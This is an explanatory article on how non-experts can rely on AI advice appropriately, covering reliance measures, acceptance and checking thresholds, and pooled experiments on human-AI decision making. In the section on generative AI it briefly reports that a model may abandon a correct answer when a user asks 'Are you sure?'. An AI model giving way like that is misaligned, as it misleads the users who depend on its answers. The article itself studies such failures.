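# What Non-Experts Need to Know About AI Failure to Rely on AI Well

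## What it means to rely on AI appropriately, and how it is measured

Relying on artificial intelligence (AI) means acting on its output. For example, a traveller comes home from the tropics with a fever and aching joints and types the symptoms into a chatbot. The reply is that this is probably influenza and that rest and fluids will be enough. The traveller can accept the reply, check it with a doctor, or ignore it. The choice matters because early dengue fever, an illness that mosquitoes spread, feels much like influenza, and a wrong reply would read just as smoothly as a correct one.

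Reliance is appropriate when the user accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. For example, if an AI tells a traveller that they have flu, overreliance means staying home when the illness is actually dengue, and underreliance means spending a day in a clinic when it is flu.

Users base this choice on a mental model, which here means their working beliefs about when the system is right and when it is wrong. For example, a user might believe that a system is good on common illnesses but unreliable on tropical ones. A mental model is accurate to the extent that it matches the system's error boundary, the line between the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Nobody knows the whole boundary for a modern chatbot, so the practical question is how little of it a non-expert can know and still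 decide well. A non-expert here is anyone without training in how AI systems work and fail, which includes most doctors and lawyers as well as their patients and clients.

### Trust, reliance and the single case

People often use "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably, but research on autopilots and factory controls separated them long before chatbots. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, treats trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour. In their model, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention may or may not lead to action. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". For example, an operator can trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to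 switch it on or because using it isn't worth the effort. Their examples of failure include relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry the ship off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See also describe several ways trust can fit or fail to fit a system. Calibration is how closely trust matches the system's actual capability. Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability. Functional specificity is the degree to which a person trusts particular functions separately instead of the system as a whole. The traveller might correctly believe that the chatbot gets nine medical questions in ten right. That belief is well calibrated, but the traveller can't tell from it whether the answer about this fever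 is wrong. With that belief alone, the traveller can only follow a blanket policy, such as accepting every answer. To accept some answers and reject others, a user needs beliefs that vary with the case.

A model's overall score can differ widely from its accuracy on a particular kind of task. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a visual perception test for models that take images, accuracy on counting questions ranged from 4.6% to 27.5% and was low even for models with good overall scores. All the tested models failed the same 61.8% of counting items. Someone who knew only a model's overall score would greatly overestimate how well it counts.

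### Two kinds of system, and where they go wrong

Studies of reliance deal with two kinds of system. One is the classifier, which picks one option from a fixed list. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment close to the traveller's problem. In it, 46 lay people judged from ten symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, with advice from a classifier. One version of the classifier had learned from a balanced set of cases, and the other from a set with too many dengue patients, which pushes a classifier towards recommending dengue too often. Participants found it harder to match their reliance to the skewed version's performance, even though its flaw can be summed up in a simple warning to be wary when it recommends dengue.

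Language models, the systems behind chatbots, write open-ended answers, and most of their flaws are hard to describe in one sentence. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a 2024 Microsoft review by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, explains why such answers are harder to judge. A model can give different answers to the same question. An answer can be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next, and often there is no answer key to check it against. A model may also abandon a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" Long text takes effort to check, and users tend to treat an answer's fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy.

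The difficulty of a question is a fair guide to how likely a human adviser is to get it wrong, because someone who can solve hard problems in a field seldom fails at easy ones. Difficulty is a much poorer guide to AI errors. An AI system can fail at tasks a child could do, even though it succeeds at tasks most people can't do. Researchers call this uneven pattern of abilities a jagged frontier.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and under a stricter score, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on each of four tries, sixteen correct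 answers in all. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that score.

If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a run of sixteen would all be right only about 61% of the time. The observed figure is far higher, so the errors must cluster in certain families. This clustering gives users a chance to learn an error boundary, because knowledge can't help them predict errors that occur purely at random. Some of the clustering is easy to describe, since visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The percentages don't indicate error rates in everyday use, though, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly.

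Judging AI by how hard a task feels can also lead people to rely on it too little. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, people got 87.2% right on questions that compare positions, such as which object is closer, but only 71.3% on questions that depend on a distance cut-off, such as how many objects are near another. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell less, from 94.2% to 85.6%, so its lead over people was larger on the questions they found harder. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. Still, a user who trusted the model less as questions felt harder would have rejected its advice where it could help most.

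### Answer, advice, answer again

To tell whether a user relied on an AI or just happened to agree with it, researchers need to know what the user would have answered alone. In the standard experiment, which psychologists call a judge-advisor system, the participant answers, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used some form of this sequence.

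Only disagreements are informative. If the participant's first answer is influenza, the AI's is influenza, and the final answer is influenza, the advice may have had no effect at all. When one party is right and the other wrong, there are four possible outcomes, which von Felten and colleagues take from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

| | User keeps own answer | User switches to the AI's answer |
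|---|---|---|
| AI right, user wrong at first | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) | Correct AI reliance |
| AI wrong, user right at first | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |

Asking for a first answer has drawbacks because it makes people think about the case before they see any advice, and someone who has committed to an answer may be slow to give it up. In ordinary use, people may not have a first answer, as with the traveller who had a fever but no diagnosis. Four of the 22 experiments came closer to ordinary use by showing the advice alongside the task, but researchers then can't observe whether people switch answers. Raees and Papangelis also point out that 20 of the 22 recruited novices, often online crowd workers doing tasks unrelated to their own lives, and that seven used a simulated AI. Novices are suitable for a question about non-experts, but the low stakes are a limitation.

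### Scepticism and discernment

Each row of the table yields a rate. The hit rate is the share of right advice that the user accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that the user accepts. The names come from signal detection theory, a framework for describing how well an observer picks out a signal from noise. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice from AI, with right advice as the signal and wrong advice as the noise. Two quantities follow:

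d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84.

The first quantity, d′, measures discrimination, the user's ability to tell right advice from wrong. One can picture how sound advice seems to the user as two bell curves, one for right advice and one for wrong, with right advice seeming sounder on average. d′ is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies this textbook definition to people working with decision aids. When d′ is zero, the user cannot tell right advice from wrong. The second quantity, c, measures response bias, the tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality. It is negative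 for a user who leans towards accepting and positive for one who leans towards rejecting. Both formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide.

An invented example shows why the two need to be separated. Suppose a user accepts 80% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice. After reading a general warning that the AI can make mistakes, which doesn't say where they occur, the user accepts 50% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice. The warning would look successful in an experiment that measured only overreliance, which has fallen from 50% to 20%. But underreliance has risen from 20% to 50%, and d′ is unchanged.

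What this does to the final answers depends on who is the better judge. Berger and colleagues give a formula for yes-or-no questions. Let h be the user's accuracy alone and a the AI's, suppose that their errors are independent, and suppose that users never change an answer the AI agrees with. Then

final accuracy = h·a + h·(1 − a)·(1 − false-alarm rate) + (1 − h)·a·(hit rate)

The first term covers cases where the user and the AI are both right, the second covers cases where the user is right to reject the AI's answer, and the third covers cases where the user is right to switch to it. The table applies the formula to the user before and after the warning, and to another user who has learned when to reject the AI's answer and when to switch to it.

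| User | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Final accuracy if AI is 80% right and user 60% | Final accuracy if AI is 60% right and user 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 | 79.6% | 73.6% |
| After the warning | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | +0.42 | 73.6% | 79.6% |
| Discerning | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 83.2% | 83.2% |

Added scepticism lowers accuracy by six percentage points when the AI is the better judge and raises it by six when the AI is the worse one. The discerning user does better in both situations. The first user, warned or unwarned, does not beat someone who simply copies whichever party is more accurate in either situation. So a study that reports only one of the two error rates cannot show whether its participants learned anything about the AI or merely became warier of it. This gap is common. Among the experiments that Raees and Papangelis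 reviewed, 13 reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance.

### Why agreement and trust are poor substitutes

Eight of those experiments also reported how often participants' final answers agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often participants switched answers after seeing its advice. Neither measure reflects whether the advice was right. In the invented example with the more accurate AI, the unwarned user agrees with it in 87.6% of cases and the discerning user in 84.0%. Ranking users by agreement would therefore put the unwarned user first, even though that user is less accurate. Agreement also rises when people and the AI know the same things, even if people don't rely on the AI.

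Questionnaires about trust have a different weakness. They usually ask about the system as a whole and produce a single number, which cannot show whether a person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. At best, the number reflects response bias, and even that relationship is weak, for the reasons Lee and See gave. Raees and Papangelis also note that people can report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

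The behavioural measures also have limits, especially with language models. Hit rates and false-alarm rates can be calculated only when there is an answer key and the user clearly accepts or rejects the AI's advice. A traveller who follows a chatbot's advice on fluids but disregards its advice on painkillers has neither accepted nor rejected the whole answer. Raees and Papangelis find that measures for such open answers remain little explored.

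Researchers also disagree about what the measures should reward. Passi and colleagues report an example from Fok and Weld, in which a person who is right 60% of the time gets advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and accepts the advice, but this time the AI is wrong. Judged by the outcome, this is overreliance, but accepting was plainly a sensible strategy, and Fok and Weld would call it appropriate. Scoring by outcome is still a reasonable way to compare groups over many cases, because this kind of bad luck averages out. It is a poor standard for a single decision, because nobody can know in advance whether the AI will be right. The traveller can only act on how likely the chatbot is to be right about a fever like this one, and how high that likelihood needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.

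## How much a user needs to know, in theory

How likely an answer must be to be right before accepting it pays depends on what the user stands to gain and lose. Suppose that accepting a right answer gains 4 cents, accepting a wrong one loses 16 cents, and declining gains nothing. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used these payoffs in an online game for paid crowd workers, to imitate high-stakes decisions. If p is the chance that the answer is right, accepting it earns on average

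4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents

This is positive only when p is above 16/20, or 0.8, which is the acceptance threshold for these payoffs. In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If a wrong answer cost 396 cents instead of 16, the threshold would be 0.99.

A threshold greatly reduces what the user has to know. The user should accept an answer whether it is 85% or 99% likely to be right, so a mental model only has to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. Mistakes near the threshold also cost little. Accepting an answer that is 78% likely to be right loses 0.4 cents on average, compared with 6 cents for one that is 50% likely to be right.

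### What a failure rule is worth

In a hypothetical batch of 100 cases with the same payoffs, the AI gets 90 right and 10 wrong. A user who accepts every answer earns 90 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 200 cents. A user who knows exactly which ten answers are wrong declines those and earns 360 cents, so complete knowledge of the error boundary is worth 160 cents.

A user can get most of that gain with much less knowledge. Suppose the user learns a failure rule, a short statement of the kind of case in which the AI tends to be wrong, such as "don't rely on it for fevers after a trip to the tropics". The rule covers 15 cases, and the AI is wrong in 8 of them. Answers in this group are only 47% likely to be right, so the user declines all 15. Of the other 85 answers, 83 are right, and the user earns 83 × 4 − 2 × 16 = 300 cents. The user declines seven right answers and accepts two wrong ones, but still gains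 100 of the 160 cents.

More detail about an AI's failures helps a user only when it improves their decisions. Suppose the user learns a second rule, which covers ten more cases with one error among them. The rule is true, because the AI is wrong more often in these cases (10%) than in the remaining 75, where it makes only one error. But a user who declines these ten as well earns 74 × 4 − 1 × 16 = 280 cents, 20 less than before. Answers in this group are 90% likely to be right, which is above the threshold, so the user should have kept accepting them. Someone who knew the 90% figure would ignore the second rule and still earn 300 cents.

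*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of information as the extra payoff from making the best possible use of it. In its example, a person loses 100 points for going without an umbrella in the rain and 50 for carrying one on a dry day, so carrying it is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above one third. Revising the forecast from 50% to 90% therefore has no value to this person, however accurate the revision is, because they should carry the umbrella either way.

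The right amount of detail also depends on the stakes, so a rule that a casual user should ignore may be well worth learning for someone with more to lose. If a wrong answer cost 56 cents, the threshold would be 93%, and the ten cases under the second rule would fall below it. Declining them would raise the total from 220 to 240 cents.

The AI's overall accuracy matters too. If 20 of the 100 answers were wrong, accepting everything would earn nothing, and perfect knowledge would be worth 320 cents. If only one were wrong, perfect knowledge would be worth 16 cents. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) proves more generally that the benefit of seeing how reliable the AI is on each task, compared with relying on it blindly, shrinks as the AI becomes more reliable relative to the stakes. Better AI therefore reduces what users need to know, unless they respond by giving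 it riskier tasks.

### When checking pays

Users can often check an answer before acting on it. Let L be the loss from accepting a wrong answer and k the cost of checking, and suppose that a check always reveals whether the answer is right. A user who accepts without checking expects to lose (1 − p) × L through errors. A user who checks pays k and avoids that loss. So checking beats plain acceptance when

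(1 − p) × L > k

For example, a self-employed person asks a chatbot whether an expense is tax-deductible. A wrong deduction would cost $200, and looking up the official guidance takes time worth $5. If the chatbot's answer is 95% likely to be right, the expected loss from not checking is $10, so the person should check. At 98%, the expected loss falls to $4 and checking isn't worth it. The break-even point is 97.5%.

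There is also a lower limit, because checking an answer that is almost certainly wrong wastes effort. If a right answer gains G, checking beats declining only when p × G > k. So the best policy is to decline when p is below k/G, accept when it is above 1 − k/L, and check in between. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy with two thresholds is optimal for a computer system that has an easily computed score for each answer and can call on a reliable check that takes more resources. The proof assumes that the scores match the true probabilities.

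*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers who can trust, verify or ignore an AI's answer. In the model, verifying is the best choice in fewer cases as its cost rises, and above a certain cost it is never the best choice. With gains of 4 cents and losses of 16, that cost is 3.2 cents.

Cheap checks can make up for a lack of knowledge. The table shows the most a user can expect to earn, in cents, on the same 100 cases, with and without checks that cost 1 cent each. It assumes the user knows how often the AI is right in each group of cases that the rules distinguish.

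| What the user knows | Without checks | With 1-cent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy only | 200 | 260 |
| First failure rule | 300 | 313 |
| Both failure rules | 300 | 319 |
| Every error | 360 | 360 |

A user who knows only that the AI is 90% accurate should check all 100 answers, because each has an expected loss of 1.6 cents. Checking them all gains 60 cents, even though the user doesn't know where the AI fails. The second failure rule had no value when the user could only accept or decline answers. When the user can also check answers, the rule adds 6 cents, because the user can use it to find cases that are too good to decline but risky enough to check.

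Real checks miss some errors. If the person with the tax question catches only half of the chatbot's errors, checking an answer that is 95% likely to be right saves $5 on average, which is what the check costs. The benefit of checking depends on the user's skill at spotting errors as well as on the AI's accuracy. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, pass it to an AI, or pass it on and check the result. The best choice can change abruptly with the worker's skill at spotting errors, so one worker should do the task by hand while another with nearly the same skill should pass it to the AI.

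Workers also decide how much to check based on their own potential loss, not their employer's. In Huang and colleagues' numerical illustration, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. A worker may therefore check less than the employer wants even with perfectly accurate beliefs about the AI, in which case teaching the worker more about AI errors would not close the gap.

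### When the alternative is deciding alone

So far, declining has been worth nothing. Often, though, someone who declines has to answer the question alone, which takes effort and may also go wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derive a threshold for this situation. Let a be the user's chance of being right alone, and let λ be the cost of the effort. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses β. The user should then accept the AI's answer when

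p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

Suppose a user is right 70% of the time and loses 4 for a mistake and 0.5 for the effort. The threshold is 0.7 − 0.5/5 = 0.6. This user should accept some answers whose chance of being right is well below 0.8, because declining them would usually lead to something worse. As the penalty for mistakes grows, the effort matters less and the threshold approaches a, the user's own accuracy. The choice then depends on whether the AI or the user is more likely to be right.

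Users therefore need to know their own error boundary as well as the AI's. The formula treats the user as equally accurate on every case, which is rarely true. Users should also compare the AI with the best alternative available. If a chatbot misdiagnoses a third of tropical fevers, that may be a good reason for the traveller to see a doctor, but not to prefer a guess that would be wrong half the time.

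The comparison becomes harder when the user and the AI draw on the same evidence. Suppose a traveller suspects influenza because of a fever and aching joints, types in only those symptoms and gets "influenza" back. That answer isn't an independent second opinion. In standard theory, extra information never harms a rational decision-maker, who can always ignore it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can harm people who count shared evidence twice. In the paper's model, such people still benefit from the AI when its information overlaps little with their own, but with a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse than having no AI. It can therefore help to know what an answer is based on, as well as how often such answers are right.

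### Relying too much, and relying in the wrong cases

A user can fall short by following the AI too often or too seldom overall, or by following it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two losses. They look at cases in which the person and the AI disagree, and define the reliance level as the share of these cases in which the person goes with the AI. They then compare four average scores:

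- The baseline, R₀, is the score from always following the AI or always following one's own judgement, whichever is better.
- The benchmark, R, is the score of a perfectly rational person who uses all the available information to choose case by case.
- The constrained benchmark, Rₘ, is the score of a rational person who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real user did.
- The behavioural score, B, is what the real user achieved.

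The two losses are

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ)/(R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B)/(R − R₀)

Dividing each loss by R − R₀ expresses it as a share of what the best possible case-by-case choice could add. This approach judges users by what they could have known when they decided, as do Fok and Weld and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

The 100 cases show how the losses differ, if declining stands in for the user's own answer and the first failure rule is the only information available. The baseline is 200 cents and the benchmark is 300. A user who accepts everything earns 200 cents. A rational person who had to accept everything would earn the same, so the whole 100-cent shortfall is reliance loss. Another user accepts 85 answers, the ideal number, but chooses the 15 to decline at random and earns 170 cents on average. This user has no reliance loss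 and a discrimination loss of 130 cents.

The names of the losses can suggest the wrong remedy. If the user who accepts everything became warier and declined 15 answers at random, reliance loss would disappear but earnings would fall by 30 cents. Both users need the failure rule. Guo and colleagues note that steps to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

They also reanalysed three published experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was so much better than they were that even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by overruling it. In another, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations caused overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance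 very little. Most of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

These estimates of discrimination loss are probably too high. The main analysis treated the observed data as the full truth about each case, so its "rational" person knew more than anyone could have known at the time. A coarser estimate, which grouped similar cases, led to the same conclusions.

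### Six candidates for a minimal mental model

The theory suggests questions to ask about six things a user might learn: a general warning, an accuracy figure, a failure rule, a confidence signal, an account of how the system works, and a checking rule.

A general warning applies equally to every case. If it only makes people warier, it can help or hurt, as with the warned user in the earlier example. In the 100 cases, where the AI's accuracy is above the acceptance threshold, each answer declined at random costs 2 cents on average. A warning would do better only if it prompted users to look harder at answers and they could recognise the doubtful ones.

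If users know how often an AI is right overall, they can decide whether to accept all of its answers or none. That accuracy figure would be worth 200 cents to someone who otherwise wouldn't use the AI. But it has to reflect the tasks the user brings. Gans compares an AI to a bridge with alternating spans of two and eight metres. The average span is five metres, but a person crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long ones, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres over the walk. Similarly, a test that gives equal weight to well-covered and poorly covered areas can make an AI look more reliable than users will find it.

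A rule about when an AI fails has to identify cases where the user should act differently, and cover enough errors to be worth remembering. The user must also be able to tell that the rule applies before knowing the right answer. A traveller who gets a fever after a tropical trip can apply the rule "The AI gets fevers after tropical travel wrong", but not "The AI gets rare diseases wrong", because they don't yet know whether their disease is rare.

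Confidence signals are numbers or phrases that indicate how likely a particular answer is to be right. Because they can vary from case to case, they could in principle replace failure rules. According to Kiyani and colleagues, a confidence score should be calibrated, so that answers with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time, and sharp, meaning that it is often close to 0% or 100%. A label of "90%" on each of the 100 answers would be perfectly calibrated but no more useful than the accuracy figure.

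An explanation of how the system works might include the fact that a language model can produce fluent text without looking anything up. Such an explanation contains no probabilities, so users would have to work out correct predictions about particular cases themselves. If they could, it might help them with kinds of cases that no failure rule covers. It could also help them notice when an answer only repeats evidence they already had.

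A checking rule requires the least knowledge of the AI, since a rough error rate may be enough. It depends more on the user's situation, because the user needs a way to catch errors that isn't too burdensome. The rule would have to make people check more when the expected loss is high and stop checking when it is low. Experiments on the burden of verification can test whether people behave this way.

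### Unknown probabilities, shifting stakes and open-ended answers

The calculations treat p as known, but users usually have to estimate it. They can do this from experience when the threshold is low. If the threshold is 80%, 14 right answers in a row on one kind of question are fair evidence that the AI exceeds it, because an AI that was right only 80% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of such a run. For a threshold of 99%, the same standard of evidence requires 299 right answers in a row, and few people will ever see that many answers of one kind and confirm them all. For high-stakes questions, users therefore need someone else's test results or a way to check the answers. Gans also shows that learning where an AI is reliable is slow when tasks differ in many ways or reliability varies sharply between similar tasks.

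The threshold changes with the stakes of each question. One proposal is to tell the model the threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that test questions should instruct a model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level t, with 1 point for a right answer and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. At t = 0.8 the penalty is 4 points, the same ratio as 16 cents to 4 cents. They acknowledge that the ideal penalty depends on the problem, the application and the users.

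In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to follow such instructions. As the confidence target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, on average across eight tests. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. On one test of factual knowledge, the model was right less than 5% of the time when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points. A user could state a threshold to this model but would still need a failure rule for questions like those.

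Open-ended answers fit the theory least well, because a long answer has no single p. If an answer contains ten claims, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 74%, so the answer as a whole falls below a threshold of 0.8 even though every claim is above it. A user would have to decide which claims matter and apply the threshold to those. Even then, people may adopt part of an answer without consciously accepting any of it. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), 47 people wrote about a short story, and those who saw a complete AI answer produced text that was closer to it in wording and sentiment. This influence is a matter of degree, so a threshold for accepting or declining an answer doesn't describe it.

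## What pooled experiments show about telling right AI advice from wrong

People who know something about where an AI fails should accept its right answers more often than its wrong ones. To measure how much more often they do, Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets from earlier experiments, with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Dermatologists judged skin lesions in two of the datasets, and endoscopists judged growths in colonoscopy videos in another two. In the other six, lay people decided whether beer and book reviews were positive, whether hotel reviews were genuine, whether videos were deepfakes, whether headlines were true, and whether an offender would be re-arrested.

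The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. They were more willing to accept right advice than wrong advice, but not by much.

A hit rate of 34% and a false-alarm rate of 20% give a discrimination, d′, of about 0.43 and a response bias, c, of about 0.63. These values are only illustrative because both rates are averages over very different tasks, but 0.43 is far below the 1.68 of the discerning user in the earlier example. The positive c means people leaned towards rejecting the AI's advice, although the AI was on average more accurate than they were.

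### The results per 100 cases

In 21% of all cases the AI disagreed with the person and was right, and in 13% it disagreed and was wrong. The table shows how many of these 34 disagreements per 100 cases would end in a right answer under different policies. The last column shows the best result that anyone with a d′ of 0.43 could get by becoming more or less willing to accept advice.

| Disagreements per 100 cases | Always keep own answer | What people did | Always side with the AI | Best possible at d′ = 0.43 |
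|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong: 21 | 0 | 7.1 | 21 | 19.1 |
| AI wrong, person right: 13 | 13 | 10.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Right answers out of 34 | 13 | 17.5 | 21 | 21.5 |

People ended up right in about 17.5 of the 34 disagreements. They would have been right in 21 if they had always sided with the AI, which takes no knowledge of individual cases. The ideal response bias would add only half a case more, and it would require accepting 91% of right advice and 82% of wrong advice. When people are this poor at telling right advice from wrong, choosing case by case is hardly worth the effort.

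If people could always tell right AI advice from wrong, they would get 34 answers right, 16.5 more than they did. Being more or less willing to accept advice in general could gain them about 4 of those 16.5. To gain the other 12.5, they would need to know better which answers are wrong.

The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so of the remaining 66 cases, the person and the AI were both right in about 56 and made the same mistake in about 10. People can't detect a shared mistake through disagreement, but they could detect it with a failure rule, because the rule applies even when the user has the same answer in mind. With the 56 shared successes included, people were right in roughly 69% of all cases alone and 73.5% with advice, compared with 77% for the AI alone.

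The averages don't show that people's problems differed between datasets. In the hotel-review dataset, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they could have gained a lot by accepting more advice. In the book-review dataset, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and their response bias was already close to neutral, so only better discrimination between right and wrong advice would have helped them much. Berger and colleagues also grouped people by their accuracy without AI and found no systematic differences in discrimination or bias between high and low performers.

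### When always siding with the AI fails

On questions with two possible answers, the AI is right in most disagreements only when it is more accurate than the user overall. For the book reviews, users would have done better by always ignoring the AI than by always following it.

In the headlines dataset, the advice came from ChatGPT 3.5, an early chatbot model, which was right only 52% of the time if "unsure" counts as wrong. Most of its errors were on true headlines. It called 20% of them false and was unsure about another 65%, but it correctly identified 90% of false headlines. Half of the headlines were false, so its "false" verdicts were right about 82% of the time. Someone who knew this pattern could have made good use of those verdicts, even though the accuracy figure alone gave little reason to use the system.

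Always accepting the AI's advice can also be a mistake when some errors do more harm than others. Compared with what people did, always siding with the AI would correct about 14 more of their own errors per 100 cases but introduce about 10 errors by the AI. This would do more harm than good if the introduced errors were, on average, over about a third more harmful than the corrected ones. That could easily happen if the AI's errors were mostly missed melanomas and the dermatologist's were mostly unnecessary biopsies.

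Users may also know things that the AI doesn't. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists performed better when they had contextual information about a case, but that AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, but the value of context is still a reason not to leave every decision to the AI.

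### Asking a second person to settle disagreements

Berger and colleagues propose a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which nobody has to judge advice. A person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also judges the case without AI advice, breaks the tie. For example, a clinic could have a doctor and an AI read every scan separately and send only the disagreements to a senior colleague.

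In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). But the procedure requires a second reviewer in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, about twice the rate at which people adopted right advice. They rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong, because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. Over the 34 disagreements, these rates give 21 right answers, the same number as always siding with the AI. The second person was barely better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people taking advice were (a d′ of about 0.48, compared with 0.43), so most of the gain seems to come from giving the AI's answer more weight. The procedure does better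 than always siding with the AI where the AI is the weaker judge. For the book reviews, for example, it improved on advice by about two points.

Whether a second person helps more than AI advice depends on how accurate that person is. In the datasets that allowed the comparison, a second person from the most accurate third raised accuracy by 5.6 to 17 points compared with AI advice, depending on the first person's skill, while one from the least accurate third lowered it by 1 to 3.3 points.

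The researchers simulated this procedure rather than running it live, by combining the answers of people who had worked without AI. A real second reviewer would probably know that the first two judgments conflicted. Other research also supports keeping judgments independent. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI did best because the two made systematically different errors. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a related design in a live trial with 70 clinicians, in which an AI compared its own assessment with the clinician's independent one. Clinicians working with the AI were 82% to 85% accurate, compared with 75% using conventional resources, but the AI alone scored 90%.

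### Meta-analyses of people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared the performance of people with AI, people alone and AI alone. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Results are given as Hedges' g, a difference in standard deviations, for which 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

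The shortfall came from decision tasks, in which people choose among options or give a number (g = −0.27). The estimate for creation tasks, such as writing text, was positive (g = 0.19), but it was based on only 34 of the 370 results and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was still statistically significant.

Relative skill mattered more. When the person was better alone, the combination beat both the person and the AI (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. In one experiment they cite, which used the same design for different tasks, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. On bird pictures, people scored 81%, the AI 73%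 and the combination 90%.

Part of this contrast would arise even if people were equally good at telling right advice from wrong in both tasks. Suppose they accepted 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice in each. By the accuracy formula given earlier, they would score about 10 points below the better party on the hotel reviews and 0.3 points above it on the birds. This is because people who mostly keep their own answers miss out on a lot of accuracy when the AI is better than they are, but lose little when they are better than the AI. The nine-point gain on the birds is too large to explain this way, so those participants probably did have some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

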